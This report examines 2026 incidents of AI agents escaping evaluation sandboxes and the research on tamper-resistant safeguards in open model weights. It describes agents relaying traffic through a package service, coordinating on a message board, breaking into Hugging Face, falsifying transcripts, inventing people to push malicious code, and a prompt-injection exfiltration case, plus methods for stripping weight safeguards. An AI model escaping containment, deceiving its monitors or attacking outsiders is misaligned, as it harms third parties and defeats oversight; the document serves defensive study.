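- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation that was using the service as a message board and a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.
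- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by agents knocked the service out. Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline.
- **6–7 July:** OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online with the known holes closed, and resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.
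- **16–17 July:** Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stolen credentials. Hugging Face recognised some of them, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

55 days passed between the first successful use of the path and the discovery of where it had led. Several people had noticed parts of the problem by then, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The alert on 19 July went off because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not because of traffic to Hugging Face.

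In July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found but still left a complicated service connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service started. On 9 July, one of them took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead.

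The package service also let agents communicate with one another, though OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the failure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To post a message, an agent needed only the permission it already had for installing packages. As the investigators understand it, the service was never designed to keep users' activity apart.

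Communication makes a weak barrier much weaker. Suppose each agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 10,000 isolated agents, about ten would escape. If the agents can talk, the first to succeed can tell the rest, and all 10,000 may get out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some were willing to spoil their own task to gather information for the group.

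In Anthropic's experience, standard components had held up and custom-built ones had failed. OpenAI's case limits that lesson, because the component that failed there was a commercial product. A component's purpose may be a better guide to whether it will hold. The makers of a hypervisor expect hostile programs to run inside it, whereas a package service is made to deliver software.

To find this kind of gap, an evaluator can draw an arrow from each machine to everything it is allowed to connect to, and follow every chain of arrows from the sandbox. If any chain reaches the internet, the isolation depends on the machines along it not relaying traffic. The evaluator has to remove a link or attack those machines to test whether they can be made to relay it. OpenAI's remedies partly follow this logic. It removed the package service from the environment, and it now bars high-risk agents from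 both direct and indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for workflows that need it.

### An approved address and everything behind it

A network that has to stay partly open usually has an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. Claude Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company then reported that instructions planted in a file could make Claude send a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy that controlled outbound traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved address.

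All of Anthropic's customers use the same address, and they can upload files there to their own accounts. Allowing data to be sent only to that address therefore did not ensure, as had been assumed, that the data would stay with the user or with Anthropic. Anthropic now treats an allowlist as granting access to every function that anyone can reach at the listed addresses.

An evaluator can look for this gap by listing everything a visitor can do at each approved address, including a visitor using someone else's account, and then trying to send a harmless file to an account unrelated to the user. Checking that unlisted addresses were blocked would not have revealed the gap, because that blocking worked.

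Anthropic's fix is a new proxy that passes a request to its service only if the request carries the token issued for that Cowork session. The proxy sits inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy stops the reported attack, but an agent with root access might be able to bypass it and the virtual machine's other network controls.

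### Access that was open on purpose

No isolation failed in AISI's case, although it looks similar. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's internal systems, and none tried to break out of it.

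In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

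A search for unknown paths would have found nothing here, because AISI knew about the path. AISI's engineers had published an exercise on 7 July in which they used frontier models (the most capable available) to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. That is a sensible exercise, but somebody had opened this connection on purpose, so it wasn't a misconfiguration.

AISI misjudged what agents would do with the access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It needed to review the agents' access for each new model, comparing what they needed with what they had. They needed to download tools, but they could also write to anyone. An ordinary allowlist wouldn't necessarily have solved this, since a site such as GitHub, where programmers share code, lets visitors post messages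 and propose changes as well as download files. The limit also has to cover what an agent may do at an allowed address.

Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that cutting the connection entirely makes some tests less realistic, which could lead a developer to underestimate a model before release. If evaluators keep the connection for that reason, they can't describe the test as isolated, and they need another way to stop an agent that attacks third parties.

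### Five ways for isolation to fail

The OpenAI incident contains two separate failures, so the four cases give five entries.

| Failure | What people believed | What was true | How long it lasted and who noticed | Check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation declared but not built | The practice network had no internet access | The connection was open | At least 12 weeks; Anthropic, on reviewing old runs | Try to connect out from inside before each evaluation |
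| Permitted service treated as part of the wall | The package service only supplied software | It could relay requests to the internet | 55 days until OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face; staff had seen signs from May | Follow every chain of connections and attack each service along it |
| Shared service between separate sandboxes | Agents couldn't communicate | They could leave messages on the package service | About ten weeks, with a break for the rebuild; responders saw it in June but let the evaluation run | Leave a harmless marker from one sandbox and look for it from another |
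| Approved address that allows too much | Data sent there would stay in safe hands | Anyone with an account could receive it | Anthropic gives no dates; somebody outside the company reported it | List and test every function at each approved address |
| Old permission, new model | Agents would use the internet to get tools | Some used it against real people | Four days of activity; AISI's general security monitoring | Review each permission whenever a stronger model arrives |

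An evaluator who ran only the first check would have passed OpenAI's sandboxes, because a direct connection from inside them really did fail.

### How isolation expires

The last row of the table describes a problem that can affect any sandbox. The attacker may be the model inside, so an unchanged sandbox can become unsafe when someone puts a more capable model in it.

In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a benchmark of 18 escape scenarios, ranging from common configuration mistakes to difficult flaws in the operating system. AISI placed each test sandbox inside a second, stronger one, so that a model could break out of the inner sandbox without reaching any real system. The most advanced models reliably escaped through the common mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one or two hours.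 Larger models succeeded more often, as did models that could use more computing.

In those tests, every successful escape used a flaw that was already public, so an administrator could reasonably have concluded that a carefully configured and fully updated sandbox was safe. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were finding flaws that nobody had reported, and an administrator can't install updates for those. The comparison isn't exact, because most of that activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

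AISI also reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the doubling time is four months and a model can now complete half-hour tasks, models would reach two-hour tasks in eight months. A barrier that would take a professional two hours to break might therefore last less than a year.

The same model becomes a stronger attacker when it has more computing power. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. A test of isolation should therefore record the model, the amount of computing power and the date, and it stops being good evidence once the evaluator uses a stronger model or more computing power.

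Some isolation weakens much more slowly as models improve. A machine with no network hardware and no link to any other machine has no connection in which a more capable model could find flaws, leaving aside covert channels, which carry information by indirect means. OpenAI's package service, by contrast, was a large program with an unknown number of flaws, and each better model was likely to find more of them.

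### What the organisations changed

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be attacking its sandbox or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person.

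Anthropic asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work by default in a sandbox that connects only to the model, and to verify this isolation before every evaluation. It also asked them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet access. The instruction still makes sense if the model turns out to have access, when the claim would have misled it about what is real.

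Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. AISI also found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Removing impossible tasks should therefore reduce attempts to get around a sandbox. The sandbox is still necessary, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

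OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so a single failure shouldn't let the code escape. It is also developing automated attacks that use its models to look for weaknesses in its own research environments. It has expanded monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports on the three changes AISI promised in August: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime. It says it has now made the changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most of its evaluations, but it calls this a first phase and says work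 remains.

### Evidence that the changes work

So far the evidence is mostly retrospective. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox software to reach something forbidden. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This is mildly reassuring about the sandbox software, but less so about how people configure it. Because the search covered past evaluations, it provides little evidence about the new measures.

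OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule for delaying barriers can be used to judge this claim. Agents got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so the delay was about three days. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. If OpenAI is right, the new system would have given responders more than a day to act.

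That would be a big improvement, but OpenAI is applying the monitor to an incident it has studied closely, and an unfamiliar attack might be harder to detect. An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert identified the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI's new rule about responding may therefore matter more than the monitor. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. AISI responded quickly, stopping every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

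Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each refers to. Traffic logs from network equipment that the agents can't reach would provide an independent record.

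Better-behaved models may not make up for weak isolation, so evaluators probably need to work on both. Newer Claude models behaved better in AISI's later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models detecting that they're being tested. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

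Outside reviewers have explained a good deal about what happened but much less about whether the repairs work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, but their investigation did not cover the company's remedies. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Such a review can find weaknesses in a company's argument but not an open connection that the company doesn't know about.

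METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR (2026) has scanned its own evaluations too and, in an initial pass, found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic and AISI have both said they intend to have METR review their incidents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. If that access extends to the test environments, METR could test the connections itself instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them.

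## Safeguards built into a model's weights

The testers in the previous section could still shut down the computers their agents ran on. A developer who has published a model's weights can't shut down downloaded copies or apply filters and network rules to them. The only safeguards left are those that training has put into the weights, which an attacker can also edit.

A model's weights contain no mechanism for enforcing rules, so a safeguard built into them can only make the model likely to refuse certain requests or unable to fulfill them. How well the safeguard survives tampering depends largely on which it does.

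Companies that keep their weights private have a milder version of this problem, since thieves may steal the weights and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close a customer's account.

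### Suppressed and absent capabilities

A model may fail to answer a question about dangerous viruses because training has taught it to refuse, or because it doesn't know the answer. If it has been taught to refuse, the capability is suppressed, but the knowledge is still in the weights. An attacker only has to remove whatever keeps that knowledge out of the answer, and even harmless training can do that by accident. If the model doesn't know the answer, the capability is absent, and the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

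Ordinary safety training mostly suppresses harmful capabilities rather than removing them. *Deep Ignorance* and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) both draw on work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves them in place. The survey concludes that safety training relies on small, localised structures in the network, which would explain why attackers can undo it so efficiently.

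*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model. Some had been trained on text about dangerous biology and then put through circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Others had never been trained on the dangerous material. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models could soon answer the biology questions again, while the others did no better than before. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the biology and couldn't have taught it, so circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights.

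### Refusal training

To train refusals, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely. Many then train the model to prefer the safer of two answers to the same request. Neither step trains the model to forget what it learned earlier.

Refusal training can work well against people who only type prompts, but it offers almost no resistance to fine-tuning, and more of it doesn't help. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (*Representation Noising*, 2024) gave a chat model extra training on refusals to 10,000 unsafe questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier rated the harmfulness of its answers 0.75 after the attack, compared with 0.47 for the same model attacked without the extra training.

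These safeguards usually make the model refuse things it shouldn't. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary safety-trained model refused 24% of safe requests. No data has been withheld from the model, so an attacker doesn't need to supply any. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmful answers to 85% of test requests, up from 13%, without training it.

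### Unlearning

Unlearning methods aim at the knowledge itself. The developer assembles a forget set of text that the model should no longer know, and a retain set of text that it should still handle. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In the simplest form of unlearning, the developer minimises

(loss on the retain set) − β × (loss on the forget set).

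The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and β sets how much weight this gets. Other methods, such as RMU, push the model's activations for harmful text towards noise. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output.

Researchers often check the result with the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, without asking for the dangerous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

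Unlearning can look successful until someone attacks the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the unlearning method RMU to a model that scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Its score fell to 31.2%, close to guessing, while its score on unrelated subjects dropped by only 1.5 points. After they fine-tuned it in 26 ways, it averaged 64.9% on the same biology questions. Most of the knowledge was therefore either still in the model or very easy to put back.

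### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and their colleagues developed RepNoise in 2024 to remove harmful information more deeply. It adds a third term to the unlearning loss:

(loss on harmless text) − β × (loss on harmful text) + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise).

The training loss has three terms. The first preserves ordinary ability, and the second makes harmful answers less likely. With only those two, training mostly changes the network's last layers, and the earlier layers still process harmful text in an organised way that an attacker can use. The third term pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise in every layer, so the later layers should receive no usable information about that text.

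An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the protection disappeared, and the attacked model scored 0.73 for harmfulness. With RepNoise applied to all layers, the model scored between 0.08 and 0.13 after various attacks, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model. RepNoise lowered scores by about a point on most tests of ordinary ability and by two points on one.

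RepNoise's resistance was narrow, though. Rosati and colleagues reported that more data or faster training could still defeat it. A different set of harmful questions could too, even though RepNoise had worked well against unseen types of harm from its own dataset. This last weakness matters a lot because an attacker will rarely use the defender's dataset.

### Training against simulated attacks

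TAR, the method behind the worked example of a checkable claim, makes fine-tuning attacks part of the training itself. It works like this:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The training program makes a copy and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. It measures how much harmful capability the attacked copy has.
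4. It changes the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
5. It repeats this with other simulated attacks, 750 times in the experiments on dangerous knowledge.

In symbols, with θ standing for the original model's weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked copy is useless for harm. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack may be infeasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

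The choice of L_TR makes a big difference. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its guesses as evenly as possible, which eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps. When they tried the more obvious choice of making the copy as wrong as possible, the attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then quickly recovered.

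The retain loss, averaged over harmless text x, has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = (loss in predicting x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_start(x)‖².

The first term of the retain loss is the ordinary language-training loss. The second penalises differences between the model's activations on harmless text x, written h_θ(x), and those of the model before TAR, written h_start(x). Without a retain loss, the easiest way to resist tampering would be to overwrite the whole model with noise.

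Tamirisa and colleagues claim that their method, TAR, resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and they test it with 500 by default. Across their 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, the model's score averaged 35.2%, compared with 61–66% for models protected by earlier methods. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, and four of the 26 brought the score back to between 60% and 68%. Adapting TAR to protect refusals helped much less. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

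TAR also reduced the model's general ability. Scores on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points. The biology version's score fell by 12.6 points, from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing gets 25%, so that version lost about 30% of the original model's margin over guessing, enough that many users would pick another model.

### Models that break when tampered with

SEAM, from Wang and colleagues, accepts that an attacker will fine-tune the model and tries to make the attempt ruin it. It uses gradients. A gradient shows how to change each weight to raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient for harmful text g_harm and the gradient for ordinary text g_ord. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to get better at harmful text, the loss on ordinary text changes by roughly

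−η × |g_harm| × |g_ord| × cos(angle between the two gradients).

When the gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the model improves at both. When they point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative, so each step towards harmful ability raises the loss on ordinary text. SEAM trains the model to bring about this second situation. Its full loss is

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(angle between the two gradients).

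L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps training stable. When Wang and colleagues removed L_refuse, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of random guessing.

SEAM slightly lowered average scores on ordinary tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. Under strong attacks, the model's ordinary scores fell below 30%, and its answers to harmful requests became meaningless. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if it scored above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% for ordinary ability, and none of their main attacks achieved this. When they tested SEAM on kinds of harm left out of its training, the gentlest attack narrowly succeeded by the same standard, with 11.7% for harmfulness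 and 49.7% for ordinary ability.

SEAM resembles Weingart's tamper-responding devices, which erase their secret when somebody breaks in. But a bank's security module may hold the only copy of the secret within the thief's reach, while SEAM destroys only the copy of the model under attack. Wang and colleagues found the ruined model extremely hard to repair, but an attacker with a backup can start again from the original file and try something gentler.

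The trap also works only against attacks that follow the harmful gradient. Kuo and colleagues built their own SEAM and TAR models and attacked them without fine-tuning. They tried 96 attack variants on one set of harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any variant worked. By that measure, the success rate rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. A single variant chosen in advance succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. Kuo and colleagues conclude that these safeguards don't eliminate the harmful knowledge learned in pretraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same kind of weakness in three other open-weight models, one of which had a self-destruct safeguard.

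### Leaving the material out

All these methods start with a model already trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed such material from the training data before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

The filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the full version, a small classifier then selects which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version discards all of them, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter.

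The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text from the missing field. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. They found no loss of ordinary ability, but warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to retrain a finished model to apply the method.

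An attacker who has the missing material can keep fine-tuning the model on it. The full 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many thousands. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data. Building the WMDP training texts and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

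The other way around filtering is to put the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well, but circuit breaking prevented this. The two defences therefore complement each other, though no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness probably matters more for today's agents, which can search the web for what they don't know. But a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it.

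Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. They explain that a technical fact comes from a few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't produce it. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime don't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick them up from almost any text. If that's right, filtering can limit what a model knows but can't ensure that it will refuse harmful requests after tampering.

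Teaching the filtered models false material in place of real biology failed. The false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with how such questions look.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

Relearning experiments test whether knowledge is gone from a model. A researcher fine-tunes the protected model on the forbidden subject and counts the training steps until it does well. If it recovers much faster than a model that never learned the subject, the knowledge was probably never removed.

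In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ten earlier methods and an unmodified model at several training speeds. They counted the steps until a model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows each model's fastest recovery.

| Model | Score before the attack | Average steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 48% | 10 |
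| Unlearning with ELM | 20% | 20 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 26% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Strict data filtering | 41% | 126 |

The ELM model began below the score expected from guessing and passed 60% after 20 training steps. That is too few steps to teach a model expert biology, so ELM had mainly suppressed the model's existing knowledge. TAR lasted about three times as long as ELM or RMU, a very modest improvement.

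The figure for filtering is harder to interpret, because 126 steps is far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues report. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology benchmark, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The unmodified Llama model also went from 48% to over 60% in ten steps, which suggests that the model learned how to take the test as well as what the answers are. Some of the filtered model's improvement probably also came from learning how to take the test, and its starting score of 41% is a poor measure of what it knew.

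Still, the result shows that the 10,000-step figure applies to one way of training and one way of scoring. The filtered model also has a different design from the Llama models in the table, so the rows aren't fully comparable. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence that the knowledge was absent, because it doesn't depend on how fast a model can learn to take a test.

### Locks that slow down training

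The evidence for the methods so far comes from experiments, and a new experiment can always overturn it. A proof that training must take a long time would be much stronger. The workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, proposed a lock intended to make further training on any task too slow and unstable to succeed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* develops the theory and proves that an attacker can undo the lock.

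The theory starts with how many steps training takes. Let D be the distance from the model's current weights to weights that suit the attacker, ε the error the attacker will accept, and L the sharpest curvature of the loss, meaning how abruptly its slope can change. If the loss is smooth, plain gradient descent gets its slope below ε within about

(L × D)² / ε² steps.

If the loss is also bowl-shaped, the best method of this type gets to within ε of the lowest loss in about

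√(2 × L × D² / ε) steps.

A defender can increase the number of steps by raising D or L. D is small for fine-tuning because a pretrained model already has most of what a new task needs. Attempts to increase D have worked badly, so the lock increases L. Making L 10,000 times larger raises the first number 100-million-fold and the second 100-fold. The formulas give a number of steps that is enough for any loss of that kind, so they don't prove that a particular attack must take that long.

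The curvature of a model's training loss can be increased without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. If b is changed to 1,000 and a to 0.001, the output stays the same. But a slight change in a now has 1,000 times the effect, and the curvature with respect to a, which depends on b squared, is a million times larger. Training then needs steps about a million times smaller to avoid overshooting, and steps that small barely move the model's other weights.

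The lock, called SpecDef, does this to whole matrices of weights. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch an input. Rosati and colleagues prove that L is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network and on how well its parts line up. If they line up badly, the bound is weak. SpecDef scales up the largest singular values in a few layers and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output.

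The lock works very well against ordinary fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 10,000, training on the biology questions broke down at every speed the researchers tried, and scores stayed near or below the level of guessing. Scores on ordinary tests changed by at most one point. But the lock stops all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason for publishing weights.

The limits come from two further theorems. According to the first, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound while leaving the model's output unchanged. This holds if the training data have a maximum size and the network's other components can't amplify their inputs very much. The researchers argue that standard models meet these conditions, though modern designs require some further technical assumptions.

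The second theorem gives the price of undoing such a lock. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model at most about k times larger. To bring M down to a manageable level m, the attacker therefore needs

k ≥ log M / log m.

If m is 100, a lock with M at one million requires k = 3, and one with M at one trillion requires only k = 6. The defender has to square M to double the attacker's effort.

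Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a small model with all its layers locked. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about 4 times larger than the locked one, and with a multiplier of 10 million, about 10 times larger. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That slowdown would inconvenience a hobbyist but not a well-funded laboratory.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the inserted layers could avoid this difficulty by reversing the change directly. Their theory also doesn't cover attackers who can train a new model from scratch, or train one to imitate the locked model's answers. The lock doesn't change the model's outputs, so prompts that already get harmful answers will still get them.

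The theorems apply only to safeguards in the weights that slow training without changing the model's behaviour. They don't cover training on filtered data, which produces a model with different knowledge. Researchers are still developing new locks. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, presents one intended to let people use published weights while making unauthorised changes harder. If it works by raising curvature, the same limits should apply to it.

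### Is a breakable lock worth having?

A lock can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can break it. Many people weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a lock that survives ordinary fine-tuning protects them from this. Rosati and colleagues call this the safety setting and recommend convergence locks only there, not in the security setting, where the attacker is determined. Locks also deter people with little skill or money. If attacking a filtered model requires tens of thousands of dollars' worth of expert data, fewer people will try.

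These safeguards may also have legal benefits. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty to take reasonable care, and could be liable if anyone can easily turn their model to serious harm. *Locking Open Weight Models* compares training locks with the copy protection on films and music, which is illegal to break even when doing so is technically easy. A lock would presumably also make it harder for someone to claim that they removed a safeguard by mistake.

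The main worry about these safeguards is how developers and governments will act once they believe in them. Names such as "tamper-resistant" and "self-destructive" suggest protection against much more than a few hundred training steps. If a laboratory publishes a model that it would otherwise have kept private, and the safeguard fails in a week, the safeguard will have made things worse, because the laboratory can't recall the model.

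Both arguments seem right, and which one matters more depends on whether the decision to publish relies on the lock. If a developer has tested a model with its safeguards removed and found that it gives little help to someone making a weapon, adding a lock has little downside and may prevent some misuse. If the unprotected model would give a lot of help, then on present evidence, refusal training, unlearning, RepNoise, TAR, SEAM and SpecDef can't justify publishing it. The case for data filtering is stronger because it can reduce what the unprotected model knows, but the developer would need to test the filtered model against someone who has the missing papers and is willing to use them.

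## Why tests can make a weak safeguard look strong

Most of what researchers know about safeguards in model weights comes from attacking them. A single successful attack shows that a safeguard can be removed, even if many earlier attacks failed, but a failed attack shows only that one attack, carried out in one way, didn't work.

Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure is

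0.995^300 ≈ 0.22.

A tester who stopped at 300 would therefore give this safeguard a perfect score about 22% of the time. But once the product is public and people have made 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.99.

### What a clean record can prove

A clean record does put some limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p gives

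p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a safeguard holds in all 300 test attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

The number n should include only independent attempts. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests and sends each one ten times. If the model nearly always treats the same request in the same way, the evidence counts as closer to 30 attempts than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%.

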